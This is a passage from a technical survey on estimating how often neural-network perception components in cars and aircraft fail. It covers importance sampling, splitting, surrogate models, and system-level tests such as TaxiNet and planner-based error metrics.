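In *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems*, Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2023) searched for landing approaches on which a neural network failed to detect the runway. The network failed in 571 of 999 tests, or 57%, but they estimated its failure probability at 0.58%. The test failure rate was much higher because the search concentrated on approaches where failure seemed likely.

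A tester also cannot divide the next search's failure count by a hundred, because the ratio depends on the network, the search method and how long the search ran. A search stuck on a plateau could even find no failures while the network fails often elsewhere.

Importance sampling corrects the bias when the tester knows how much more often the search picks each scene than operation would. If $q(x)$ is the distribution the tests came from, each failure counts $p(x)/q(x)$ instead of 1:

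$$\hat P = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,\mathbf 1\{x_i \text{ fails}\}.$$

When a tester oversamples some conditions, the raw failure rate is biased. Weighting each failure by its condition's share of driving divided by its share of tests removes the bias, but the estimate can then depend on very few tests. Suppose 1% of driving happens at dusk, but a tester runs half of 200 tests at dusk. The network fails 20 of the 100 dusk tests and one of the 100 daytime tests, a raw failure rate of 10.5%. Each dusk failure gets a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02 and each daytime failure 0.99/0.5 = 1.98, so the estimate is (20 × 0.02 + 1.98)/200, or about 1.2%. The one daytime failure contributes 83% of that estimate, and a second would nearly double it.

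The correction also needs a known $q$ that gives every possible failure some chance of selection. A genetic algorithm or simulated annealing doesn't normally provide such a $q$. Even with suitable weights, the tester may not know how accurate the result is. *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (2025) points out that earlier work on guided test selection couldn't estimate this error from a single run, and develops a method that can.

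### What plain random sampling costs

If a tester draws scenes independently from the operating conditions, the share of failures is an unbiased estimate of the failure probability. When there are no failures at all, the tester can still set an upper bound. A network with failure probability $p$ passes $n$ tests in a row with probability $(1-p)^n$. This falls to 5% when $p$ is about $\ln(20)/n$, so with 95% confidence

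$$p \lesssim \frac{3}{n}.$$

*Missing data as data* credits this "rule of three" to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. After 3,000 scenes without a failure, the bound is 0.1%. One failure in n scenes raises the bound to about 4.7/n. Consecutive frames from one drive are not independent, so 3,000 of them support a much weaker claim. The bound does not apply to failure-free tests from a guided search.

Measuring a small rate takes far more tests than bounding it. The standard error of the estimate, relative to $p$, is $\sqrt{(1-p)/(pn)}$. Getting it down to 10% takes about $100/p$ tests, enough to produce 100 failures. For a rate of $10^{-6}$ that means $10^8$ tests, as *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026) also calculates. (A 10% standard error still leaves the estimate off by more than 10% about a third of the time. Being within 10% with 95% confidence takes nearly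 four times as many tests.)

If each test takes 30 seconds, as in the detailed simulator of the emergency-braking study, $10^8$ tests take 95 years on one machine. Just showing that the failure rate is below $10^{-6}$ takes 3 million failure-free tests, or almost three years. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) cites a much stricter target for aviation, at most $10^{-9}$ catastrophic failure conditions per flight hour. Showing by testing that a system meets this target would take three billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years with one aircraft.

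Plain sampling uses only the verdicts, so a graded value doesn't make it any cheaper.

### Multilevel splitting

Multilevel splitting uses a graded value to break a rare event into a series of likelier ones. For a classifier, it works like this:

1. Draw 10,000 scenes from the operating conditions and compute the margin of each.
2. Find the level that the lowest tenth of the margins fall below, say 8. The chance of a margin below 8 is then about 0.1.
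3. Discard the other 9,000 scenes and copy the remaining ones until there are 10,000 again.
4. Change each copy in many small random steps, rejecting any step that takes the margin above 8. The acceptance rule also accounts for how likely each scene is in operation, so the copies spread out into an approximate random sample of operating scenes with a margin below 8.
5. Find the level that the lowest tenth of these scenes fall below, say 5.5, and continue until the level reaches 0.

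The failure probability is the product of the shares:

$$P = P(m \le L_1)\; P(m \le L_2 \mid m \le L_1)\cdots P(m \le 0 \mid m \le L_{K-1}).$$

Multiplying six conditional probabilities of 0.1, one per level, gives a failure probability of $10^{-6}$, so no level requires estimating a probability smaller than 0.1. With 10,000 scenes per level, the relative standard error would be about 7% if the random steps produced independent samples from the correct distribution at each level.

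The final level is the ordinary pass/fail boundary. The earlier levels affect the method's efficiency but not the probability it estimates. A pass/fail monitor provides no intermediate levels, so the method reduces to plain sampling.

Webb and colleagues adapted the method to neural networks. Their main addition was a stopping rule, because the level never reaches 0 if a network has no failures. Their program stops when the running estimate drops below a chosen minimum and reports the estimate as zero.

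The first experiment tested splitting on a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide, using 500 properties that formal verifiers had already settled. Of these, 172 had counterexamples and 328 did not. Splitting classified all 500 correctly. Plain sampling with $10^{10}$ inputs per property missed eight of the rarest violations and took about three minutes per property, compared with about three seconds for splitting.

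Larger networks had no verified answers, so they compared splitting with plain sampling wherever plain sampling could still find failures. On a DenseNet image classifier with about two million parameters, the estimates agreed. Splitting took 5 to 15 minutes per estimate, and plain sampling took about an hour.

Each small step in the procedure needs another run of the network. With 10,000 inputs and 1,000 steps each, as in the collision experiment, one level takes about $10^7$ runs. Estimating a failure rate of $10^{-6}$ then takes about $6 \times 10^7$ runs, not much less than the $10^8$ needed for plain sampling. For a rate of $10^{-12}$, the procedure takes about $10^8$ runs, compared with $10^{14}$ for plain sampling. Using fewer steps reduces the number of runs but leaves the samples more alike. Structural engineers use a version called subset simulation. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026)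 estimate in *SCARCE* that it needs about $10^5$ tests for a rate of $10^{-5}$, compared with $10^7$ for plain sampling.

The image experiments also estimated only the chance that random pixel changes to one image would change its label, which is narrower than the chance of failure in operation. Webb and colleagues tracked this probability for a digit classifier as it was trained to resist pixel changes of up to 0.1. For changes of up to 0.3, the probability began to rise after about 20 rounds of training. A yes/no test would probably have missed this rise, since a counterexample may have existed at that distance throughout.

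### Where splitting goes wrong

The theory behind splitting assumes that scores vary continuously, but many scores for perception components don't. If a detector misses the car in 40% of scenes and each of these gets an overlap of 0, all of them tie for the worst score, so there is no distinct worst tenth to keep.

A misleading score is harder to notice. Suppose dusk scenes, a tenth of the total, have margins around 2 but never fail, while daytime scenes have margins around 8 except in a narrow dip that contains all the failures and has a probability of $10^{-5}$. The first 10,000 scenes have only about a 10% chance of including one from the dip. In the other 90% of runs, the program keeps the dusk scenes, pushes them towards lower margins and never finds the failures. Repeated runs would mostly agree on a wrong estimate, so small differences between runs are weak evidence of accuracy.

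Importance sampling has the same weakness when the search adapts $q$. *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) gives an example with three failure regions in which an adaptive method misses one and produces a biased estimate.

### Neural bridge sampling

Splitting treats a scene just above the current level as worthless. Sinha and colleagues replace this hard cut-off with a gradual one. Let $f(x)$ be a safety score, with $f(x) \le \gamma$ meaning failure. A failing scene keeps its full weight, and any other scene gets the weight

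$$e^{-\beta\,(f(x)-\gamma)}.$$

At $\beta = 0$ every scene has the same weight. At $\beta = 1$ a scene 2 points above the threshold has a weight of 0.14, and at $\beta = 3$ it has a weight of 0.002. Raising $\beta$ in stages moves the sample from ordinary scenes to failures, and the program estimates the fraction of the total weight that remains after each stage. The product of these fractions, with a final correction, gives the failure probability.

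Because the weight changes smoothly, the sampler can follow the gradient of $f$ towards failure. The method also trains a normalizing flow, a neural network that reversibly reshapes one distribution into another. The flow maps the distribution at each stage to roughly the same bell-shaped distribution, so neighbouring stages overlap and the ratios are easier to estimate.

The researchers gave each method the same budget, between 50,000 and 100,000 simulations depending on the problem, and repeated each experiment ten times. These are typical errors as a percentage of the true failure probability, converted from the mean squared errors they report:

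| System | Failure probability | Plain sampling | Splitting | Neural bridge sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car climbing a hill | 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 49% | 74% | 31% |
| Rocket landing in gusts | 2.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 105% | 18% | 10% |
| Racing driver A | 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 104% | 101% | 48% |
| Racing driver B | 9.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 98% | 90% | 35% |

The racing drivers are the closest to perception testing because their networks plan from images, but they are also the hardest case for the method. The renderer provides no gradients, so the researchers fitted a Gaussian process to the scores and used its gradients instead. The reference values came from only 2 million plain simulations, which would contain about 50 failures for driver A and 19 for driver B. The racing figures therefore measure only the spread between runs, and a consistent error wouldn't show up in them.

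A later paper, *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024), argues that such methods generally work only in low-dimensional problems unless the system provides gradients. The results mostly fit this claim. The rocket problem had 100 wind parameters, but its simulator supplied gradients. In *From Research to Practice* (2026), engineers at driving companies said that they already use techniques like subset simulation, but that scenario spaces with many dimensions are a key limitation.

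None of these methods is worth using when failures are common. On their synthetic test problem, Sinha and colleagues found plain sampling more efficient when the failure probability was above about one in a thousand.

### Estimating the rate from true/false results

The runway detector returns corner positions and a box, but Moss and colleagues recorded only whether it detected the runway. They generated images in the flight simulator X-Plane, varying the approach angle from 1 to 7 degrees and the distance to the runway from 0.1 to 4 nautical miles. They assumed that in operation, angles cluster around 3 degrees with a standard deviation of 0.5, and short distances are more likely than long ones.

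Bayesian Safety Validation fits a Gaussian process to the results so far. A Gaussian process makes unbounded predictions, so if it were fitted directly to zeros and ones, it could predict a failure probability of 1.2. The method therefore transforms each result $y$ with the logit function, $\ln(y/(1-y))$. The logits of 0 and 1 are infinite, so it first replaces them with values slightly inside that range. If it uses 0.01 and 0.99, for example, a pass becomes −4.6 and a failure becomes +4.6. The method fits the Gaussian process to these numbers, then applies the inverse function to its predictions to get values $\hat f(x)$ between 0 and 1. The model predicts failure where $\hat f(x)$ is at least 0.5.

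Each round adds three tests, one from each of these rules:

- **Exploration** picks the scene with the largest $\hat\sigma(x)\,p(x)^{1/\alpha t}$, where $\hat\sigma$ is the model's uncertainty, $t$ is the number of the round and $\alpha$ is a constant.
- **Boundary refinement** picks the largest $\big(\hat f(x)(1-\hat f(x)) + 0.1\,\hat\sigma(x)\big)\,p(x)^{1/\alpha t}$. The product $\hat f(1-\hat f)$ peaks at $\hat f = 0.5$, on the predicted boundary between passing and failing.
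- **Failure-region sampling** draws a scene at random from the region where the model predicts failure, allowing for some uncertainty, with likelier scenes drawn more often.

The exponent $1/\alpha t$ makes the search start with common scenes and gradually include rare ones. A scene that is 1,000 times as likely as another has a 1,000-fold advantage when $\alpha t = 1$ but only a twofold advantage when $\alpha t = 10$.

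After 333 rounds, the program estimates the failure probability from the model instead of from the 999 results directly. It lays a grid of 500 by 500 points over the two parameters and computes

$$\hat P = \frac{\sum_i p(x_i)\,\mathbf 1\{\hat f(x_i) \ge 0.5\}}{\sum_i p(x_i)}.$$

This is a form of importance sampling that uses the grid instead of random draws. It needs no further runs of the detector, and the large share of failures among the tests doesn't bias the estimate.

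The estimated failure probability settled at $5.8 \times 10^{-3}$ after just over 400 tests. Plain sampling would have found about 6 failures in 999 tests, giving a relative standard error of about 41%, and would have needed about 17,000 tests to reach 10%. But the detector's true failure probability is unknown and the estimate has no confidence interval, so its stability doesn't show that it is accurate.

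### How well the surrogate works

Moss and colleagues compared their method, Bayesian Safety Validation, with others only on three artificial problems with known answers. Plain sampling and an adaptive sampling method each got 252,500 tests per run. Bayesian Safety Validation reached lower errors with fewer than 1,000 tests on all three problems, and with close to 100 on two of them.

They also kept the Gaussian process and changed only how the program chose its 999 tests. The errors, relative to the true failure probability, were:

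| How tests were chosen | One curved region | Two squares | Three regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform random | 26% | 17% | 4.9% |
| Latin hypercube (evenly spread random points) | 45% | 24% | 10% |
| Sobol sequence (evenly spread fixed points) | 51% | 27% | 0.8% |
| Grid | 58% | 26% | 0.3% |
| The three rules | 0.7% | 0.7% | 0.1% |

On the curved region, the surrogate built from Latin hypercube points classified 99.2% of the parameter space correctly, but its estimate of the failure probability was off by 45%. The misclassified region evidently had enough probability under the operating distribution to distort the estimate. High overall accuracy is therefore poor evidence that a surrogate gives the right failure probability.

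Another experiment used 90 tests on the two squares, with different combinations of rules:

| Rules used | Share of tests that failed | Error in the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Exploration only | 4% | 4.4% |
| Boundary refinement only | 41% | 94% |
| Failure-region sampling only | 71% | 22% |
| Exploration and boundary refinement | 19% | 18% |
| Exploration and failure-region sampling | 32% | 10% |
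| All three | 30% | 3.6% |

Exploration gave nearly the best estimate, although it chose its tests without using the verdicts. A Gaussian process with fixed settings is uncertain wherever few tests are nearby, whatever their results. With only five repetitions, the difference between 4.4% and 3.6% may not mean much. The clearer result is that failure-region sampling found the most failures but gave a poor estimate.

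### When the system returns a probability

In Section IV.H, Moss and colleagues replace the true/false result with a number between 0 and 1, where 0.5 or more means failure. They test this on the artificial problem with three failure regions, not on the runway detector. The Gaussian process now fits the transformed numbers, and failure-region sampling favours scenes with higher predicted values, which lie farther past the boundary. After 999 tests, the error was 1.2%, and 54% of the tests had failed.

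With true/false results, the error on the same function was 0.1%. This comparison doesn't show whether graded values help or hurt, because the graded test also assumed a different operating distribution, with every point equally likely. Favouring severe failures may suit a developer who wants to fix the worst ones first, but it is less useful for estimating the failure probability, which depends on where the failure boundary lies, not on how severe the failures are.

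### Learning a graded value from verdicts

A tester with only pass/fail verdicts can also use splitting by constructing a score. In *SCARCE*, Wang and colleagues train a network to turn each image into a list of numbers, so that known failures and known passes lie in different regions. The score measures how close a new image is to the failures, and subset simulation takes its levels from that score.

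Wang and colleagues tested the learned score on 100 images of handwritten digits with random perturbations. The reference estimate, from a million plain samples per image, was an average failure probability of 0.40%. Five versions of the learned score also gave 0.40%, while conventional subset simulation gave 0.96%. Wang and colleagues attribute the conventional method's error to a badly placed threshold, so their headline improvement of 400 to 500 times may be due more to that threshold than to learned scores.

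The method needs labelled failures before it starts, and these are hard to get when failures are rare. A guided search could supply them, but the score might then work only for the kinds of failure the search found. Wang and colleagues also prove that, even if the program stops early, the estimate is at most 20 times the true value, with 95% confidence. This limits how far the estimate can overstate the risk, but safety engineers usually worry more about understating it.

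### What the number depends on

The assumed operating distribution can affect the estimated failure rate more than the network does. Suppose a runway detector fails only on approaches steeper than 5 degrees. If angles have a standard deviation of 0.5 degrees around 3, it fails about 3 times in 100,000. With a standard deviation of 1 degree, it fails 2.3% of the time, about 700 times as often. Moss and colleagues stress that their estimate depends largely on the choice of distribution and recommend learning it from flight data. Sinha and colleagues assume the distribution is known. In their hill-climbing example, a verifier had proved that the controller always succeeds when the car starts at rest, but a tiny random starting speed produced the failures in the table.

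The surrogate adds its own error by misclassifying inputs close to a failure boundary, as *Two-stage Design for Failure Probability Estimation with Gaussian Process Surrogates* (2024) shows. *AK-MCS-C2* (2026) addresses this with conformal prediction, which uses a model's errors on known cases to set error bounds for new ones. The surrogates in that paper and in *Surrogate-Guided Adaptive Importance Sampling for Failure Probability Estimation* (2026) both predict a real-valued score, so neither paper directly covers a monitor that returns only true or false.

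Estimation gets harder with more parameters because the number of grid points grows exponentially. A grid with 500 values per parameter has 250,000 points for two parameters and about $2 \times 10^{32}$ for twelve. Moss and colleagues suggest adaptive importance sampling for larger problems, but they don't test it in their runway experiment.

All of these estimates describe failures in the simulator. *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study of testing at several companies, warns that a simulator good enough for testing planning or control may still be unsuitable for perception. One participant added that a network can behave differently after engineers convert and compress it for the car's computer. Two simulators may also produce different verdicts on the same driving test, and Sorokin and colleagues trained classifiers to predict when this will happen. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving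 Systems Testing* (2026) notes that repeated runs in one simulator can have different outcomes, which makes the simulator's difference from reality harder to measure.

*Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) uses prediction-powered inference to correct a rate estimated in simulation. The tester runs many simulations, repeats a few real trials in the simulator, and adds the average difference between the paired results (real minus simulated) to the simulated rate. Suppose the component fails in 2% of 10,000 simulated scenes, in 10 of 200 real trials, and in 6 of the simulated copies of those trials. The corrected failure rate is 2% + (5% − 3%) = 4%.

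How much this helps depends on whether the simulator gets individual trials right. If 4 of those failures occur in both versions, the standard error is about 1.4 percentage points, hardly better than the 1.5 points from the real trials alone. For rare failures, the number of real trials limits the precision of the estimate. Even if all 200 agreed with the simulator, the rule-of-three upper bound on the disagreement rate would still be 1.5%, which is 15,000 times a simulated failure rate of $10^{-6}$.

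## When a perception error matters to the whole system

A failure probability based on a component-level specification counts every violation equally. Missing a car parked in a side street counts as much as missing a pedestrian just ahead, though only the second error is likely to hurt anyone. To distinguish between them, a tester has to examine how the rest of the vehicle responds to each error.

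### The argument for a system-level specification

Seshia argues that testers should begin with the whole system. Spelled out, the argument has four steps:

1. Nobody can define formally what makes a patch of pixels a car, so nobody can write a complete specification for a car detector.
2. People can define what the vehicle must do, such as always keep a minimum distance, $\Box\,(\mathrm{dist} > \Delta)$, without mentioning pictures or labels.
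3. Some perception errors lead to a violation of this requirement and others don't, and the network's output alone doesn't show which are which.
4. A tester should therefore write the system-level requirement first and use it to decide which component errors to look for.

The first step is true of pictures in general but matters less in a simulator, where the renderer supplies the correct answer for each picture. The argument depends mostly on the third step, which experiments can test.

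However, a tester who checks only the vehicle's behavior can miss perception faults, because other parts of the system may compensate for them. For example, a radar can detect what a camera misses. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that re-planning can also compensate for perception errors when the car's actions feed back into the simulation. A detector that loses a pedestrian in every third frame might pass every such test, then cause a crash once snow blocks the radar or another company installs the detector in a car without radar. A system-level pass applies only to the combination of network, sensors and controller that the tester used.

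The argument is about where to start, so it still holds despite this objection. But the objection is a reason for the tester to also record component errors, including those that did no harm.

### Two stand-ins for the network

In their emergency-braking study, Dreossi and colleagues examined both levels. A simulated car drives towards a stationary vehicle. Radar measures the distance up to 30 metres. Beyond that, the braking system relies on a camera and an image classifier, and it enters a warning mode if the classifier detects a vehicle. To avoid a collision, the distance must always stay above zero. The car can start at any speed up to 40 miles per hour and any distance up to 60 metres, and the picture can be any colour image of 1,000 by 600 pixels.

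There are $256^{1{,}800{,}000}$ such images, so the researchers first took the images out of the problem. They replaced the classifier with two stand-ins, one that is always right and one that is always wrong. For each stand-in, they mapped the starting speeds and distances from which the car meets the requirement. Comparing the two maps sorts the starting conditions into three groups:

| Always-right classifier | Always-wrong classifier | What this means |
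|---|---|---|
| No collision | No collision | The classifier's errors shouldn't matter |
| No collision | Collision | The classifier's answer may decide the outcome |
| Collision | Either | The car crashes even with perfect classification |

The region of uncertainty contains the starting conditions that are safe with an always-right classifier but unsafe with an always-wrong one. If $U^+$ and $U^-$ are the sets of starting conditions that are safe with the always-right and always-wrong classifiers, respectively, the region is $U^+ \setminus U^-$. The tester needs to examine the real network only for starting conditions in this region.

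The first row depends on the assumption that constant error is the worst case. A classifier that detects the vehicle in one frame and loses it in the next could make some controllers behave worse than one that never detects it, and testing with the two stand-ins can't rule this out. The maps also come from sampled simulations, so their edges are approximate.

### Sampling road images

The researchers then looked for pictures that real classifiers get wrong. They placed a car on a picture of a desert road and varied its sideways position, its distance and the brightness, each on a scale from 0 to 1. They chose 1,000 combinations with a lattice sequence, in which point $i$ of $m$ is

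$$\big(i/m,\ \{i\alpha_1\},\ \{i\alpha_2\}\big),$$

where $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ are irrational numbers and the braces keep only the part after the decimal point. Like the Halton sequence, this spreads the points evenly.

AlexNet and Inception-v3, two networks trained on ImageNet, classified each picture, and the researchers recorded only whether each network detected a car. They interpolated between these results to build an approximation of each network that takes little compute to run. On 300 new random pictures, the approximation disagreed with AlexNet 8.7% of the time and with Inception-v3 17.3% of the time. AlexNet usually recognised a car in either lane but often missed one in the middle of the road, perhaps because few of its training pictures showed cars there.

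The last step joined the two analyses. A starting distance of 40 metres corresponds to 0.2 on the picture's distance scale. At a brightness of 0.2, the approximation predicted that AlexNet would miss a car near the middle of the road, so the researchers simulated the complete braking system with such a picture. These are the results for this and other starting conditions:

| Starting speed and distance | Classifier | ρ |
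|---|---|---|
| 25 mph, 40 m | Misses the car | −24.60 |
| 27 mph, 45 m | Misses the car | −23.86 |
| 31 mph, 56 m | Misses the car | −24.38 |
| 28 mph, 50 m | Error, but harmless | 9.93 |
| 24 mph, 35 m | Error, but harmless | 7.40 |
| 25 mph, 45 m | Error, but harmless | 7.67 |
| 27 mph, 45 m | Detects the car, now at the right of the picture | 9.09 |
| 31 mph, 56 m | Detects the car, now at the left of the picture | 12.41 |

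The last two rows have the same speed, distance and brightness as two of the collisions, but the other car's sideways position is different. With this change, AlexNet detects the car and the braking system avoids it. This is good evidence that the missed detection caused those collisions.

In the study, the falsification tool Breach used the Boolean semantics to map where the requirement holds, which requires only a yes or no for each starting condition. It used the quantitative semantics to turn the requirement into an objective function, which it minimised to search for a collision.

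For this requirement, ρ is the smallest distance during the run. A value of 9.93 means that the car never came closer than 9.93 metres. A negative value, such as −24.60, evidently means that the simulated car drove through the obstacle and kept going, so it measures how far the car overshot, not how severe the crash would have been. The run that started at 31 mph began with 54% more kinetic energy than the one that started at 25 mph, but its ρ is slightly less negative. Ranking the crashes by severity would require the speed at contact, which isn't in the formula.

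### Harmless misclassifications

Inception-v3 misclassified a picture of a car 4.88 metres away, although it classified nearly all similar pictures correctly. This isolated error would be a valuable find in a test of the network alone, but it had no effect on the full system. At that distance, well within radar range, the braking system ignores the classifier, and simulations gave the same outcomes with Inception-v3 as with the always-right stand-in. The car using the braking system crashed from that distance at any starting speed of 4 mph or more, whatever the network's output. The error was therefore harmless only in the sense that it did not change the outcome.

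The researchers' second system, run in a different simulator, had no radar as a backup. The car braked only when its network detected a cow on the road. The network was 95% accurate on its validation pictures, but most simulations using pictures it got wrong ended in a collision with the cow. The share of component errors that matter therefore depends heavily on the rest of the system.

### Keeping an aircraft on the centreline

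TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing system, steers an aircraft along a runway. A neural network uses images from a camera on the right wing to estimate the plane's distance from the centreline and its heading error, and a handwritten controller turns these estimates into steering. Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020) tested TaxiNet with VerifAI and the flight simulator X-Plane in *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*. The researchers at Berkeley and Santa Cruz didn't know at first which images Boeing had used for training, so they couldn't target gaps in the training set.

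Boeing required the plane to stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline. For this requirement, ρ is 1.5 metres minus the largest deviation during the run. (The paper describes ρ as the greatest deviation beyond 1.5 metres, which has the opposite sign.) Many tests started the plane up to 8 metres off the line, so their requirement was weaker. The plane had to get within 1.5 metres of the line in the first 10 seconds and stay there until the run ended at 30 seconds.

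The weaker requirement has the form "eventually, within 10 seconds, always". Each starting moment in the first 10 seconds has a smallest margin from then on, and ρ is the largest of these. A later start leaves fewer readings that could lower the minimum, so starting at second 10 always gives the largest value. ρ is therefore 1.5 metres minus the largest deviation between seconds 10 and 30.

The tests varied the plane's position and heading, the clouds, the rain and the time of day. Random sampling was enough to find failures. In over 4,000 runs, TaxiNet met the weaker requirement only 55.2% of the time, and the plane left the runway in 9.1% of them.

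To find the causes, the researchers plotted ρ against each parameter:

- In the early morning, TaxiNet consistently failed, because the light was dim.
- Between about 1,350 and 1,500 metres along the runway, the plane veered off completely, with ρ around −30. Another runway crosses there and interrupts the markings.
- On clear afternoons, performance rose and fell irregularly. The researchers suspected the plane's own shadow, which moves across the picture after noon. When they turned off shadows in the simulator, the fluctuations disappeared.

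With this many runs, pass rates for each half-hour would probably have shown the early-morning problem too. But ρ also distinguished a plane 2 metres off the line from one 30 metres off, which made the crossing stand out.

None of this shows whether the network or the controller was at fault. To find out, the researchers repeated the failed runs but gave the controller the true position and heading. This test uses the always-right stand-in again, but after the search instead of before it. The plane met the requirement every time, so the network's estimates were responsible for all the failures.

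They then retrained the network on new pictures, keeping the training set the same size:

| Version | Met the requirement | Left the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 55.2% | 9.1% |
| Random scenes | 82% | 3.9% |
| Scenes from the Halton sequence | 83% | 0.6% |
| Extra scenes near the crossing and the runway's start | 86% | 0.5% |

The second and third versions had almost the same pass rate, but the second left the runway more than six times as often. A tester who recorded only whether each run met the 1.5-metre requirement would have rated them about equal.

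Concentrating on failures helped less than might be expected. The last version still strayed several metres at the crossing, and it did worse than the other retrained versions on the rest of the runway. In another experiment, the researchers further trained the version that had been trained on random scenes, using 20% more pictures. Adding random scenes raised its pass rate from 82% to 85%. Adding scenes from a distribution that the search had learned from failures left it at 82%, and adding only pictures of the crossing lowered it to 73%.

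### Giving the component a requirement of its own

Simulating a whole vehicle for every version of a network takes a lot of computation, so researchers have looked for component-level tests that reflect the system's requirements. One of these is the perception contract, which *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) defines as a map $M$ from each true state $x$ to a set of permitted outputs $M(x)$. The network's output must lie in $M(x)$, at least in a stated range of environments, and the system must stay safe whichever permitted output it receives.

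This gives a Boolean test for single pictures, with a tolerance derived from the system. In the traffic-cone scenario, a contract could allow large underestimates of the distance but almost no overestimation, since only overestimates delay the lane change. The difficult part is the second condition, which requires a safety proof for the rest of the system.

### Weighting errors by their effect on planning

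A graded alternative is to run the vehicle's planner twice, once on the true objects and once on the detected ones, and measure how much the plan changes. *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics* (2020) introduced such a measure, called planning KL-divergence (PKL):

$$\mathrm{PKL} = \sum_{0 < \Delta < T} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\Big(p_\theta(x_{t+\Delta} \mid o^*)\ \Big\|\ p_\theta(x_{t+\Delta} \mid A(s))\Big).$$

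Here $o^*$ are the true objects, $A(s)$ are the objects that detector $A$ finds in the sensor data $s$, and $p_\theta$ is a neural planner's probability distribution over the car's position $\Delta$ seconds from now. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how much two distributions differ and is zero when they are the same, so a perfect detector scores 0, as *Object criticality for safer navigation* (2024) notes.

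Suppose that at one moment the planner considers only two positions, stopped and moving. Given the true objects, it assigns them probabilities of 90% and 10%. If the detector misses a pedestrian and the probabilities become 10% and 90%, the divergence is 1.76. If the detector instead misses a parked car and the probabilities become 88% and 12%, the divergence is 0.002.

PKL can change a lot when ordinary accuracy barely changes. *The efficacy of Neural Planning Metrics* (2020) compares PKL with mean average precision, a standard summary of how well a detector finds objects. For one detector, mean average precision was 0.49 when the car was standing still and 0.51 when it was moving very slowly, but average PKL rose from 0.13 to 1.35, meaning that the detector's errors affected the plan much more once the car was moving.

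The PKL score also depends on the planner. *Injecting Planning-Awareness into Prediction and Detection Evaluation* (2021) argues that when PKL gets worse, a tester can't easily tell whether the detector or the planner is responsible, because a better planner might cope with the same errors. *Check Your Blind Spots* (2026) uses this dependence to save computation. Its method probes the planner with hypothetical objects to find where an object would change the car's action, and runs the detector at high resolution only there. With regions fitted to the planner in use, the method predicted braking and warnings about as well as processing the whole picture did, using 3.6 to 5.1 times fewer pixels. The regions had to match the planner, so a map of important errors made for one planner may not suit another.

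PKL can also miss an error that almost changes the planner's behaviour. In an example from *Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (2023), the detector reports nonexistent objects close to the car. The car's behaviour hardly changes, so PKL is near zero, but the planner's internal costs, which it uses to compare possible paths, change sharply. Comparing these costs reveals the error. Similarly, a classifier's margin can fall a long way before its label changes.

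A tester without a planner can estimate a perception error's consequences from geometry. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics* scores each error by how hard the car would have to brake or steer to avoid the resulting collision. *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (2026) uses simple constraints on the predicted boxes and checks its score against the collision rate in full simulations. Without such a check, a geometric score reflects only its designer's opinion about which errors are dangerous.

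The errors fed to the planner have to be realistic too. *The Decision Value of Perception Compute* (2026) runs two published planners on 1,440 recorded traffic situations, using the true objects, the objects a low-compute detector would report, and the objects a full detector would report. The full detector's recall was 0.12 higher than the low-compute detector's. A statistical model of detection errors, fitted to another dataset, predicted a gap of 0.34 and so exaggerated how often the choice of detector would affect the plan.

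### From a confusion matrix to a requirement

*Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications* (Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray, 2021) uses a network's confusion matrix to calculate the probability that a car meets a temporal-logic requirement. The matrix is a table that gives, for each true class, how often the network outputs each label.

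In one example, a car drives along a row of road cells towards a stretch of sidewalk next to cell 57. If a pedestrian is on the sidewalk, the car must stop in cell 56, and otherwise it must not stop there. At each step, the network classifies the sidewalk as having a pedestrian, another object or nothing on it, and the controller treats the result as correct. "Pedestrian" makes the car slow down to stop, "object" makes it slow to a speed of 1, and "empty" makes it speed up. The speed can change by at most 1 per step.

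The car's next state depends only on its current state and the label. The probability of moving from one state to another is therefore the sum of the confusion-matrix entries for all labels that cause this move. The result is a Markov chain, a model in which the next state depends only on the current one. Existing software can compute the probability that the chain satisfies a formula.

Take a car that starts at speed 10 with a pedestrian on the sidewalk. Slowing to a stop takes 10 + 9 + … + 1 = 55 cells, which is all the room there is, so the car has to slow down at every step. In the first nine steps, either "pedestrian" or "object" achieves this. In the tenth, only "pedestrian" does. The network labels a pedestrian correctly with probability 10/15 and as an object with probability 2/15, so the car stops where it should with probability

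$$\left(\tfrac{12}{15}\right)^{9} \times \tfrac{10}{15} \approx 0.0895.$$

(The paper prints 0.895, with the decimal point one place too far to the right.)

Mistaking the pedestrian for an object is an error that helps the car stop. The same formula shows how much depends on the kind of error, even among networks that recognise the same share of pedestrians:

| Labelled "pedestrian" | Labelled "object" | Labelled "empty" | Probability of stopping correctly |
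|---|---|---|---|
| 10/15 | 5/15 | 0 | 67% |
| 10/15 | 2/15 | 3/15 | 8.9% |
| 10/15 | 0 | 5/15 | 1.7% |

Every entry in a confusion matrix comes from counting labels, so this method needs no graded values. But it needs more than a right-or-wrong verdict, because it depends on which wrong label the network gave.

Raising recall makes the car more likely to stop for pedestrians. If precision falls as a result, the car also stops more often when nobody is there, which violates the other half of the requirement. Badithela and colleagues conclude that maximising either measure alone can't satisfy every requirement.

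The calculation treats errors at different steps as independent, but a real network tends to repeat its mistakes because consecutive pictures look alike. If it gave the same label at every step, the car in the example would stop correctly 67% of the time instead of 8.9%. For other requirements, assuming independence severely understates the risk of failure. If a car needs only one correct detection in ten steps and the network misses a third of the time, independent errors would cause a failure in about one of every 59,000 approaches, while fully repeated errors would cause one in every three.

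### Ranking rules instead of adding them up

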